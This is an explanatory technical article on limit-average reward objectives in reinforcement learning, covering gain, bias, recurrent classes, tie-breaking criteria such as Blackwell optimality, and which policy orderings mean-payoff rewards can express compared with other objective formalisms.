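# Limit-average reward objectives in reinforcement learning and which policy orderings they can express

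## Environments, policies and orderings of policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, with numerical rewards as feedback. A limit-average objective scores the agent by its mean reward per step over an infinite run. Operations researchers call this score the gain, and computer scientists who work on verification call it the mean payoff. The main alternative is the discounted sum, in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

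The limit average suits tasks with no natural end, such as answering requests on a web server or controlling a heater with a thermostat. Researchers call these tasks continuing, to distinguish them from episodic tasks like a game of chess, which finish and start again. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, give process control and monitoring as examples. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, add inventory management and content recommendation, where the designer cannot reset the environment.

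If a thermostat runs forever, total reward is a poor measure of its performance, because a good thermostat and a mediocre one can both accumulate an infinite total. Two remedies are to discount later rewards so that the sum is finite and to divide the total by the number of steps.

### States, actions and policies

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A transition consists of a state, the action taken there and the state that follows. A reward function assigns a number to each transition.

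*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives. It defines the environment as the MDP without its reward and treats the objective separately, so that one can compare what different kinds of objective can express in the same environment.

A two-state switch is a convenient small environment. Each step in state 0 gives a reward of 1, and each step in state 1 gives a reward of 0. In either state, the agent can choose "hold", which switches to the other state with probability 0.2, or "flip", which does so with probability 0.8.

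A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy chooses them, possibly at random, based only on the current state. In the switch, a stationary policy is determined by the probability p of leaving state 0 and the probability q of leaving state 1, each between 0.2 and 0.8. Four of these policies are deterministic, since the agent can hold or flip in each of the two states.

A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far, as in "hold until state 1 has occurred three times, then always flip". Subramani and colleagues rank only stationary policies, arguing that common algorithms such as Q-learning produce no other kind.

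### Discounted sums and limit averages

Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, and E for the expected value over the randomness in the environment and the policy. The discounted sum of a policy π, for a discount factor γ of at least 0 and below 1, is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

and its limit average is

J(π) = lim (n → ∞) of (1/n) · E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ ].

For stationary policies in a finite environment this limit always exists.

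Suppose the switch gives rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 over its first five steps. With γ = 0.9, these rewards contribute 1 + 0 + 0 + 0.729 + 0.656 = 2.385 to the discounted sum. If the same rewards came in the order 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, they would contribute 2.195. The five-step average is 3/5 = 0.6 in both cases.

The limit average of a reward sequence is the value its running averages converge to, and the first five rewards do not determine it. In the first sequence, the running averages are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.6. If every later reward is 0, the running average falls to 0.006 after 500 steps and the limit average is 0, while the discounted sum stays at 2.385. If the same five rewards repeat forever, the limit average is 0.6 and the discounted sum is about 5.82.

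A common interpretation of the discount factor γ is that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this interpretation and an example in which, at γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting therefore favours reaching a goal sooner, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

In the switch, let f be the long-run share of time the agent spends in state 0. Over a long run, the agent leaves state 0 as often as it returns, so f·p = (1 − f)·q, which gives f = q/(p + q). The reward is 1 in state 0 and 0 in state 1, so f is also the limit average. In any finite environment, a policy's long-run frequencies are the shares of time it spends on each transition, and its limit average is the sum, over all transitions, of frequency times reward.

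For the four deterministic policies the scores are as follows, with γ = 0.9 for the discounted sums.

| Policy | Limit average | Discounted sum from state 0 | Discounted sum from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold in 0, flip in 1 | 0.8 | 8.20 | 7.20 |
| Hold in both | 0.5 | 6.09 | 3.91 |
| Flip in both | 0.5 | 5.32 | 4.68 |
| Flip in 0, hold in 1 | 0.2 | 2.80 | 1.80 |

All three columns have the same best and worst policies but differ in how they rank the ones in between. The limit average ranks "hold in both" and "flip in both" equally, whereas the discounted sum gives the higher rank to whichever of the two earns more in the early steps, which depends on the starting state.

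### Orderings and expressive power

Each column of the table induces a policy ordering, a ranking that allows ties. Formally, it is a total preorder, so any two policies are comparable, and if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. The full ordering covers the randomised stationary policies as well as the four in the table.

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the meaning of a reward function is an ordering of this kind. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Doubling every reward in the switch and then adding 3 changes every limit average but leaves the ranking of policies the same.

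A formalism is a way of stating objectives, and its expressive power is the set of policy orderings it can produce in each environment. Subramani and colleagues call formalism X at least as expressive as formalism Y if, in every environment, X can produce every ordering that Y can. This test is strict, since one ordering in one environment that Y can produce and X cannot is enough to refute the claim. If X and Y can each produce an ordering that the other cannot, neither is more expressive. The test is lenient in another respect, because the designer can choose a different reward function for each environment.

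The number of possible orderings grows quickly with the number of policies. Four deterministic policies can already be ranked in 24 ways without ties. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) examines an environment with four such policies, sets aside half of the rankings by symmetry, and finds that discounted rewards can produce six of the remaining 12.

Even when the aim is to find the best policy, the whole ordering matters because it also ranks the policies that fall short. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid world that contains a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it does not rank walking straight into the fire against standing still at the start, though most people would be confident that walking into the fire is worse.

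How an objective orders policies below the optimum matters in practice because training often stops short of the best policy. Wan and colleagues ran four well-known deep-learning algorithms on five simulated robot tasks without resets, with ten runs of 3 million steps each. In three of the tasks (swimming, standing up and walking on four legs), none of the algorithms learned a reasonable policy in most runs. In one run they examined closely, a humanoid robot stayed in a small, low-reward region of its state space for a long time, although a way out existed. Such an agent ends up with a policy somewhere in the middle of the ordering. Subramani and colleagues argue more generally that when the optimum is out of reach, an objective that orders all policies correctly is more likely to provide a useful training signal than one that is correct only about which policies are best.

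*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that two reward functions with the same policy ordering have the same optimal policies, but the converse fails. Similarly, in the switch example, the limit average and the discounted sum have the same best policy but order the other policies differently. A translation from one objective to another is optimality-preserving if every policy that is optimal for the new objective is optimal for the old one. It is order-preserving, the stronger condition, if it keeps the whole ordering, including among poor policies.

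The argument for whole orderings has limits. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing any policy's rank, can still change which policies an agent has learned after a fixed amount of training. The ordering therefore does not determine what training will produce. Expressing the whole ordering is also a demanding standard, since a formalism can fail it over the relative rank of two policies that no sensible training run would reach.

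### Where a run can end up

A limit average depends only on long-run behavior, so it matters which states the agent can keep visiting indefinitely under a policy. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Under a given policy, a state is recurrent if an agent that starts there is certain to return, and transient otherwise. Recurrent states are grouped into recurrent classes. Once the agent enters a recurrent class, it never leaves and keeps revisiting the states in it.

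If an agent walks down a corridor into a room, the door locks behind it, and it then moves between the room's two chairs forever, the corridor is transient and the two chairs form one recurrent class. An environment is unichain if every stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class. The two-state switch is unichain because every policy leaves each state with probability at least 0.2 and so keeps visiting both.

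In one example environment, a corridor forks into two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. The reward per step is 1 in one room and 0 in the other. Each room is a recurrent class, and the limit average from inside a room equals that room's reward per step. From the corridor, the limit average equals the probability that the policy picks the room with reward 1. An environment is multichain if some policy has more than one recurrent class, as in this example. Within any one class, the limit average is the same from every starting state.

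An agent in a multichain environment can sometimes recover from its mistakes. If the doors did not lock and the agent could choose to stay or cross over, a policy of always staying would still have two recurrent classes, but an agent following a better policy could leave the bad room. An environment is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, attribute the real difficulty to environments that are not communicating, and argue that these are common: a robot that descends a steep slope may be unable to climb back up. Wan and colleagues give the example of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that cannot stand up after a fall, and note that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy in such an environment.

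Much of the theory assumes a unichain environment. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026), a simple way to obtain one is to give every state a small probability of returning to the starting distribution. A 1% chance per step of returning to the corridor makes the forked building unichain, but it also changes the environment so that no choice of room is final.

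### Goals about whole runs

Some goals are hard to state as a reward for each transition. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for conditions on an endless run, each of which is either true or false of that run. Its main operators read almost like English:

- **Always:** the server never overheats.
- **Eventually:** the backup finishes at some point.
- **Until:** the server refuses logins until the update is complete.
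- **Next:** an alarm sounds at the following step.

Operators in linear temporal logic (LTL) can be combined. For example, "always eventually P" means P happens infinitely often. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, which in LTL becomes "no petrol until there is petrol and, from the next step on, always no petrol". A policy's score under an LTL objective is the probability that its run makes the formula true.

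LTL cannot express every condition that a finite automaton can check. A standard example, which *Temporalized logics and automata for time granularity* credits to Wolper (1983), is "P holds at every even step", with no condition on the odd steps. An automaton with two states can check this by alternating between "even" and "odd" and rejecting the run if P ever fails on an even step. Conditions that a finite automaton can check on infinite runs are called ω-regular, and they include every condition LTL can express. A Büchi automaton, one common type of automaton for infinite runs, accepts a run if it passes through certain marked transitions infinitely often.

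A reward machine uses the same kind of finite memory to determine rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, illustrate it with an agent that delivers coffee to an office. The machine starts in a state that gives no reward. When the agent picks up coffee, the machine moves to a second state, where arriving at the office earns a reward. If the machine then returns to its first state, the task never ends, and with a reward of 1 per delivery the limit average is the number of deliveries per step. Arriving at the office thus earns 1 or 0 depending on whether the agent picked up coffee first, which an ordinary reward function over locations cannot express.

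A reward machine with a single state is an ordinary reward function. With more states, the agent can treat the pair of environment state and machine state as its current state, and a stationary policy over these pairs amounts to a history-dependent policy in the original environment. A reward machine has finite memory, so it cannot keep an unbounded count of visits to a state. The machine also does not determine how its rewards are aggregated. Subramani and colleagues use a discounted sum, while *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* uses a limit average, so a claim about what reward machines can express may hold for only one of the two.

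## Writing down a limit-average objective

In a finite environment, the limit that defines the limit average always exists for stationary policies, but a policy with memory can keep the running average from converging. To rank such policies too, a designer must replace the limit with something else, and different replacements give different rankings.

### Averages that never settle

Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, illustrate the problem with a single state and two actions, which give rewards 0 and 1. Suppose the agent collects 1 for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on, doubling the block length each time. At the ends of the first six blocks, the running average is 1, 1/3, 5/7, 1/3, 21/31 and 1/3. Each block is longer than all the earlier blocks combined, so it outweighs them in the average. The average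 returns to exactly 1/3 after each block of zeros and gets closer to 2/3 after successive blocks of ones.

The usual replacements for the limit are the lim inf (limit inferior) and the lim sup (limit superior). The lim inf is the limit, as n grows, of the lowest running average from step n onwards. The lim sup uses the highest running average instead. In the example, the lim inf is 1/3 and the lim sup is 2/3. With bounded rewards, both always exist, and they are equal exactly when the ordinary limit exists.

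*History-dependent evaluations in POMDPs* (2020) describes the lim inf as the choice of a decision-maker who is pessimistic about the length of the game. For costs, the pessimistic choice is the lim sup, because the lim inf of a reward is minus the lim sup of the negated reward (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, 2011). *Examples Concerning Abelian and Cesaro Limits* (2013) allows either limit in the definition of an average cost.

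The designer must also decide whether to take the expectation before or after the limit. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at the start. On heads it follows the block sequence, and on tails it follows the same sequence with ones and zeros exchanged. The expected reward at every step is 1/2, so the expected average is always 1/2, although the average within each run keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The table compares this policy with the plain block policy and a policy that alternates between 1 and 0.

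| Score | Blocks | Coin, then blocks | Alternate 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the lim inf | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lim inf of the expected average | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lim sup of the expected average | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expected value of the lim sup | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

In each column the scores never fall from top to bottom, and Grand-Clément and colleagues note that this holds for every policy. Each row ranks the three policies differently. Authors use different rows, with Grand-Clément and colleagues taking the expected lim sup and Brázdil and colleagues the expected lim inf. Subramani and colleagues take the ordinary limit of the expected average, which is enough for the stationary policies they rank.

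The choice of score matters much less to someone who only wants the best policy. In the example, always taking the action with reward 1 scores 1 in every row. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that in a finite environment some deterministic stationary policy is optimal under all four scores at once. This holds even if an adversary picks the transition probabilities, provided that the set it picks from is closed and its options for each state and action do not depend on its picks elsewhere. The scores can disagree on the best policy when the agent cannot observe the state. *History-dependent evaluations in POMDPs* gives an example with two states and no observations in which a policy with infinite memory achieves a higher lim sup than any policy with finite memory, whereas infinite memory never helps when the score is the lim inf.

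### Why stationary policies avoid the problem

A stationary policy turns a finite environment into a finite Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. With probability 1, the chain eventually enters a recurrent class and stays there. Within the class, the ergodic theorem (a law of large numbers for Markov chains) implies that the share of time the agent spends on each transition converges to a fixed number with probability 1. The running average of the rewards is a weighted sum of these shares, so it converges too. Since the rewards are bounded, the expectation of the limit equals the limit of the expected averages, and all four scores agree.

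"With probability 1" allows exceptions. In the two-state switch, a run could spend one step in state 0, two in state 1, four in state 0 and so on, and its average would never converge. Under any stationary policy, each finite stretch of that run has positive probability, but the infinite run has probability 0.

Brázdil and colleagues extend the argument to policies with finite memory, because the environment and the memory together still form a finite chain. The block policy is not in this class because the agent must count blocks of unlimited length. The argument also covers reward machines, provided that the policy depends only on the environment state and the machine state.

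The environment must also be finite. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) discusses an example from Puterman's 1994 textbook with infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state i, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 − 1/i or move to state i + 1 for a reward of 0. A deterministic stationary policy either settles in some state i and averages 1 − 1/i, or moves on forever and averages 0. An agent that stays i times in each state i before moving on averages 1, which no deterministic stationary policy can reach.

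### The gain as reward times frequency

The rule that the gain (the limit average) is the sum of frequency times reward follows from counting transitions. Over the first n steps, the total reward is the number of times each transition occurs, multiplied by its reward R and added up over all transitions. Divide by n, take the expectation and let n grow. The counts become long-run frequencies d, and

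J(π) = Σ d(s, a, s′) · R(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all transitions from a state s through an action a to a state s′. The policy and the environment determine d, and the designer chooses R.

To find the frequencies, let f(s) be the long-run share of time in state s and P(s′ | s) the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. The agent must enter each state as often as it is there, so

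f(s′) = Σ f(s) · P(s′ | s), with the sum over all s,

and the shares add up to 1. In a unichain environment these equations have exactly one solution. For the switch, the solution is the share q/(p + q) for state 0, where p and q are the probabilities of leaving states 0 and 1.

Take the policy "hold in 0, flip in 1", for which p = 0.2 and q = 0.8. The agent spends 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8 of its time in state 0. The frequencies of the four possible moves are:

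- **From 0 to 0:** 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- **From 0 to 1:** 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- **From 1 to 0:** 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- **From 1 to 1:** 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

A reward of 1 for each step in state 0 gives a gain of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. If the designer rewarded each change of state instead, the same frequencies would give a gain of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.

Textbooks write the formula with matrices as g = P\*r. Here g is the vector of gains from every starting state, r lists the expected one-step reward r(s) for each state s, and the limiting matrix P\* lists the long-run share of time in each state for each starting state. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, define P\* as the limit of the averages of the powers of the transition matrix P. The averaging is necessary because the powers themselves may not converge. If there are two states and the agent switches at every step, the powers of P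 alternate between two matrices, while their averages approach a matrix with 1/2 in every entry.

The construction also works in reverse, and Brázdil and colleagues show how to turn frequencies that satisfy the balance equations into a stationary policy. In each state, the policy chooses each action in proportion to its frequency there. Suppose a designer wants the switch to be in state 0 on 60% of steps, with the agent always holding there. The switch then leaves state 0 on 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of steps, so it must also leave state 1 on 12% of steps. It is in state 1 on 40% of steps, so it must leave that state with probability 0.12/0.4 = 0.3. The agent can achieve this by flipping with probability 1/6 in state 1 and holding otherwise.

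### The evaluation equation and the bias

The bias h(s) is the expected total, over the whole run from s, of each reward minus the gain. Comparing it across starting states shows how much better one is than another, which the gain alone does not show. For example, the switch gives an immediate reward of 1 from state 0 and 0 from state 1, but its gain is 0.8 from both.

A single step from s yields r(s) − g more than the gain, after which the agent continues with the bias of the next state. Rearranging gives the average-reward evaluation equation for a policy whose gain is the same from every state:

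g + h(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s′ | s) · h(s′), with the sum over all s′.

For "hold in 0, flip in 1", the two equations are

0.8 + h(0) = 1 + 0.8·h(0) + 0.2·h(1)

0.8 + h(1) = 0 + 0.8·h(0) + 0.2·h(1).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives h(0) − h(1) = 1. Under this policy the next state is 0 with probability 0.8 from either state, so starting in state 0 is worth exactly one extra reward. For general p and q the difference is 1/(p + q). It rises to 2.5 for "hold in both", because the agent tends to stay in its starting state, and falls to 0.625 for "flip in both".

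The equations determine only the difference h(0) − h(1). Adding 10 to both h(0) and h(1) adds 10 to each side of each equation, because the next-state probabilities sum to 1. One can fix the values by setting h(1) = 0, which gives h(0) = 1. The definition of bias as a total instead requires the biases to average to zero when weighted by the long-run frequencies. In the switch this means 0.8·h(0) + 0.2·h(1) = 0, so h(0) = 0.2 and h(1) = −0.8. These values are the first step's reward minus the gain, 1 − 0.8 and 0 − 0.8, because every later step has an expected reward of 0.8.

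The bias can be used to calculate the expected total reward over a finite run. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the total over N steps as N times the gain, plus the bias of the starting state, minus the expected bias of the state after N steps. For ten steps of the switch, the total is 8 + 0.2 − 0 = 8.2 from state 0 and 7.2 from state 1. Adding the same constant to every bias doesn't change the total.

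The total that defines the bias does not always converge. If rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 with a gain of 0.5, the running total of reward minus gain alternates between 0.5 and 0. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) therefore defines the bias as the long-run average of the running totals (a Cesàro limit), which is 0.25 here.

Yang, Chen and Chi's *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the bias span, the gap between the highest and lowest bias, to measure how much early reward varies with the starting state. The policy "hold in 0, flip in 1" has a bias span of 1 in the switch.

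### How the gain depends on the starting state

In a unichain environment, a stationary policy's gain does not depend on the starting state. The agent eventually reaches the policy's only recurrent class, and the reward it collects before then is finite, so that reward does not affect the long-run average.

In a communicating environment, a policy's gain can depend on the starting state, but the highest achievable gain is the same from every state because the agent can always reach the best region. Yu and Heidt note that this is also true in weakly communicating environments, which add states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. In a general multichain environment, even the highest achievable gain can depend on the starting state.

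When the gain varies between states, the evaluation equation needs a companion, and g becomes a function of the state:

g(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · g(s′)

g(s) + h(s) = r(s) + Σ P(s′ | s) · h(s′).

In the example with the corridor and two locked rooms, if the agent picks the room with reward 1 with probability 0.7, the first equation gives the corridor a gain of 0.7. The corridor has no reward, so if we set the bias to zero in both rooms, the second equation gives the corridor a bias of −0.7. The agent forgoes an expected reward of 0.7 by spending one step there. The equations would also allow a different constant for the bias in each room, because the rooms are separate recurrent classes.

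The optimality equation uses the best action in each state instead of a fixed policy's action, and its biases can be even less determined. Yu and Heidt warn that its solutions can differ by more than a constant even in a communicating environment. Suppose two rooms have an open door between them, and the agent earns 1 for staying in either room and 0 for crossing. The highest gain is 1, and any two biases that differ by at most 1 solve the equation, because staying is then at least as good as crossing in both rooms.

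The starting distribution can also change the policy ordering. Suppose instead that each step in the first room earns 1 and each step in the second earns 0, whether the agent stays or crosses. "Always stay" has a gain of 1 from the first room and 0 from the second, while "always cross" has a gain of 1/2 from both. If the agent starts in the first room with probability 0.9, "always stay" scores 0.9 and ranks above "always cross". If that probability is 0.1, "always stay" scores 0.1 and ranks below it. A designer in a multichain environment must therefore specify the starting distribution as part of the objective.

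An expected gain can also be a value that no single run produces. The gain from the corridor is 0.7, but every run averages either 1 or 0. Brázdil and colleagues describe a file server where each user has a 20% chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of one at 20 kB per second. The expected speed is 416 kB per second. The server's operator can use that figure, but a user may care more about the probability of getting at least 1,500 kB per second. Maximising the probability that a run's average exceeds a threshold is a different objective, and it can rank policies differently.

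Some mixtures of outcomes require memory. In another of their examples, the agent can stay in its first state or cross permanently to a second. If a stationary policy crosses with positive probability, the agent eventually crosses with probability 1. For half of all runs to stay in the first state and half to end in the second, the agent must toss a coin once and remember the result. This matters when the designer has separate rewards for the two states and wants to balance them. With one reward function, as noted above, a stationary policy is always among the best.

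In multichain environments, the gain can also jump when a transition probability changes only slightly. In an example from Grand-Clément and colleagues, the agent leaves a state with reward 0 with probability α per step. It then enters one of two traps. With probability 1 − α, it enters the trap that gives reward −1 per step, and otherwise it enters the one that gives reward 0. At α = 0.01 the agent is certain to leave eventually, and the gain is −0.99. At α = 0 it never leaves, and the gain is 0. For any fixed discount factor, the discounted sum changes continuously with α. A designer who estimates probabilities from data therefore needs to know whether a rare transition is possible at all, which may not be clear from a finite sample.

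### Breaking ties with early rewards

Rewards over any finite number of steps don't affect the gain, so very different policies can have the same gain. Yu and Heidt give a minimal example. The agent can stay in a state forever with reward 0, or leave it once for a reward of 1 and then receive 0 forever. Both policies have a gain of 0, but from the starting state the bias is 0 for staying and 1 for leaving. If leaving gives a reward of −1 instead, its bias is −1 and staying is better.

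A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest possible gain from every state and, among stationary policies with that gain, the highest bias from every state. Biases can be compared across policies only if bias is defined as a total, because a definition that leaves in an arbitrary constant could reverse the result. Every finite environment has a bias-optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary.

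Ignoring bias can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward. In a second example from Yu and Heidt, the agent can take a direct route to an exit for a total reward of −K, or a route one step longer for a total reward of 2. Beyond the exit it earns 1 per step forever, so the gain is 1 either way. The longer route earns K + 2 more before the exit but delays the final stage by one step, so its bias is K + 1 higher.

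Among policies with suboptimal gain, bias can favour different policies from different states. In the switch, "hold in both" and "flip in both" tie with a gain of 0.5. From state 0 their biases are 1.25 and 0.3125, and from state 1 they are −1.25 and −0.3125, so bias favours holding from state 0 and flipping from state 1. If bias is used to break ties across the whole policy ordering, the ordering can therefore depend on the starting distribution, even in a unichain environment.

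Overtaking optimality compares cumulative rewards directly. A policy is overtaking-optimal if, against any rival and from every starting state, its lead in expected total reward has a lim inf of at least 0. This is a natural standard, but sometimes no policy meets it. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, gives an example in which the agent's first choice leads to one of two reward sequences:

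- **First action:** 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …
- **Second action:** c, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …

The first action's lead in total reward alternates between 2 − c and −c. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing sign, so neither action permanently overtakes the other. Both actions have a gain of 1, however large c is.

Average overtaking resolves such cases by averaging the lead over time. In the example, the average is 1 − c, so the first action is optimal exactly when c is at most 1. In finite environments, average overtaking and bias optimality select the same policies. Bias optimality is also called "0-discount optimality", "1-optimality" and, in Blackwell's original terminology, "near optimality".

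Jonsson also asks whether a criterion could be less selective than this and still respect early rewards. He lists five conditions on a ranking of reward sequences:

- Raising the reward at any step, without lowering it at another, makes a sequence strictly better.
- Swapping the rewards at two steps makes no difference.
- A sequence that is strictly better whenever both are cut off at a late enough step is at least as good overall.
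- Delaying two sequences by one step, and putting the same reward in front of both, preserves their ranking.
- Adding the same sequence of rewards to both preserves their ranking.

He proves that if a stationary policy is optimal among stationary policies under any ranking that meets these conditions, it is also average-overtaking-optimal among them. A designer who accepts all five conditions must therefore reject any stationary policy that is not bias-optimal among stationary policies. Ranking policies by gain violates the first condition. The conditions concern expected rewards, so they do not suit a risk-averse designer.

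Blackwell optimality, which requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, is stricter still. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) calls it perhaps the most selective criterion. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, another gives the same reward one step later, and no rewards follow in either case. The two actions tie on gain, bias and overtaking, but only the first is Blackwell-optimal, since any discounting makes the later reward worth less.

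*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a hierarchy from gain optimality (level −1) through bias optimality (level 0) to Blackwell optimality, which requires optimality at every level. For each level above 0, Boone and Tuynman treat the negative of the previous bias as a reward and compute its bias. In the example, the next-order bias is −1 for the immediate reward and −2 for the delayed one, which breaks the tie. Every finite environment has a Blackwell-optimal policy.

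These refinements make the optimal policy sensitive to tiny changes in reward. Boone and Tuynman describe two policies with gains of 2 and 2 + θ, where θ is unknown and near 0. The second policy is better if θ is positive, however small, but if θ is exactly 0, the gains tie and the first policy is better because its bias is higher. No finite amount of noisy data can establish that θ is exactly 0. Boone and Tuynman prove that a learning algorithm can still recommend the right policy with probability approaching 1, but in a case like this it can never stop with a guarantee that its recommendation is correct.

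## Testing whether a limit average can express an ordering

A reward function orders policies by their gain. A designer usually starts with an ordering and needs to know whether any reward function produces it.

### Limit averages among 17 formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms over finite environments and stationary policies. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself, they prove whether the first is at least as expressive as the second. When it is not, they prove this with a small counterexample.

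Of the other 16 formalisms, 11 can express every limit-average ordering and five cannot.

| Formalism | What determines a policy's rank | Expresses every limit-average ordering? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted rewards | Expected discounted sum | No |
| Reward machines | Expected discounted sum of the machine's rewards | No |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the formula is true | No |
| Regularised rewards | Discounted sum minus a penalty on action probabilities | No |
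| Outer nonlinear rewards | A function of the expected discounted sum | No |
| Inner nonlinear rewards (one or several reward functions) | Expected value of a function of each run's discounted sums | Yes |
| Functions from runs to numbers | Expected value of any function of the run | Yes |
| Outer multi-objective rewards, and two equivalents | Any function of several expected discounted sums | Yes |
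| Generalised outer multi-objective rewards, and two equivalents | Any ranking of lists of expected discounted sums | Yes |
| Functions from policies to numbers | Any number for each policy | Yes |
| Direct policy orderings | The designer's own list | Yes |

Limit averages cannot express all the orderings of any other formalism in the table.

The 11 successes have limited practical value. Inner nonlinear rewards succeed because the designer can choose rewards and a discount factor that give every run a different discounted sum. The sum therefore identifies the run, and an arbitrary function can map it to the run's limit average. Subramani and colleagues point out that this needs unlimited numerical precision, which no computer has. Their construction for outer multi-objective rewards may need a separate reward function for every transition.

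The proof for functions from runs to numbers is more direct. If the function assigns each run its limit average, a policy's expected value is its gain. However, the published proof relies on the false claim that every run's average converges if rewards are bounded. The doubling blocks of ones and zeros are a counterexample. The conclusion still holds for stationary policies, because in a finite environment the runs without a limit have total probability 0. The function can assign those runs any fixed number, such as 0, without changing any stationary policy's score.

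The five failures have different causes. The scores of discounted sums and reward machines change continuously with the policy, whereas a gain can change discontinuously. A temporal-logic formula can only give a run the value 0 or 1.

Regularised rewards subtract a penalty at each step that depends on the policy's action probabilities in the current state. The counterexample has a hall and a room, and the agent is equally likely to start in either. In the hall, actions A and B both lead to the room. In the room, C leads back to the hall and D stays. With rewards of 2 for A, 0 for B, 2 for C and 3 for D, the gains are:

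- **A in the hall, D in the room:** 3
- **B in the hall, D in the room:** 3
- **A in the hall, C in the room:** 2
- **B in the hall, C in the room:** 1

A regularised reward ties the top two policies only if A and B are equally good after subtracting the penalties. The bottom two policies also differ only in A and B, so they would tie as well.

Outer nonlinear rewards apply a function f to the expected discounted sum. A simplified version of the counterexample has two rooms. In the first, actions A, B and C keep the agent in the room and give rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Action X gives 0 and moves the agent permanently to the second room, where every step gives 4. A policy that always chooses A, B or C has a gain of 1, 2 or 3 respectively, and any policy with a positive chance of choosing X has a gain of 4.

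Suppose that some discounted rewards and some f reproduced this ordering. Consider policies that mix A with X. As the probability of X falls from 1 to 0, the discounted sum moves continuously from the sum for "cross immediately" to the sum for "always A". All these policies tie except "always A", so f must give the same score to every sum on this path before the endpoint. The same applies to B and C. Because f must give different scores to "always A", "always B", "always C" and crossing, their sums must all differ. At least two of the three "always" sums lie on the same side of the sum for crossing. The path from crossing to the farther one passes through the nearer one, so f gives the nearer one the same score as crossing, although it should rank lower.

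### Policies with equal frequencies must tie

A policy's gain is the sum of each long-run frequency times its reward, so two policies with the same frequencies have the same gain under every reward function. An ordering that ranks one of them above the other is therefore not a limit-average ordering.

Subramani and colleagues give an example in which an agent starts at a fork. The upper path passes through state A and the lower path through state B. Both lead to state C, where the agent stays forever. The limit average depends only on the reward for staying at C, so it is the same for both paths. A discounted sum can rank the upper path higher with a reward of 1 for entering A. The temporal-logic formula "eventually A" can also rank it higher, because the formula is true only on that path.

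The same problem arises whenever the designer cares about how the agent reaches a permanent destination, such as how much damage a robot does on its way to a charging station. Abel and colleagues note that even a discounted sum cannot separate policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. A limit average also cannot separate policies that differ only in a state the agent visits finitely often under both, provided that the choice there does not change the agent's chance of reaching each permanent destination.

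This test cannot rule out any ordering if every policy keeps visiting every state. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) notes that policies and frequencies correspond one to one in that case. The two-state switch is such an environment.

### Mixtures that coincide

A limit average cannot express some orderings even though all the policies have different frequencies. The standard example is the exclusive-or task, which Abel and colleagues use to show what discounted sums cannot express. The agent alternates between a left state and a right state, choosing action A or B in each. The designer wants the agent to use each action in exactly one of the two states. Policies AB and BA (left action first) should therefore tie, and both should rank above AA and BB, which should also tie.

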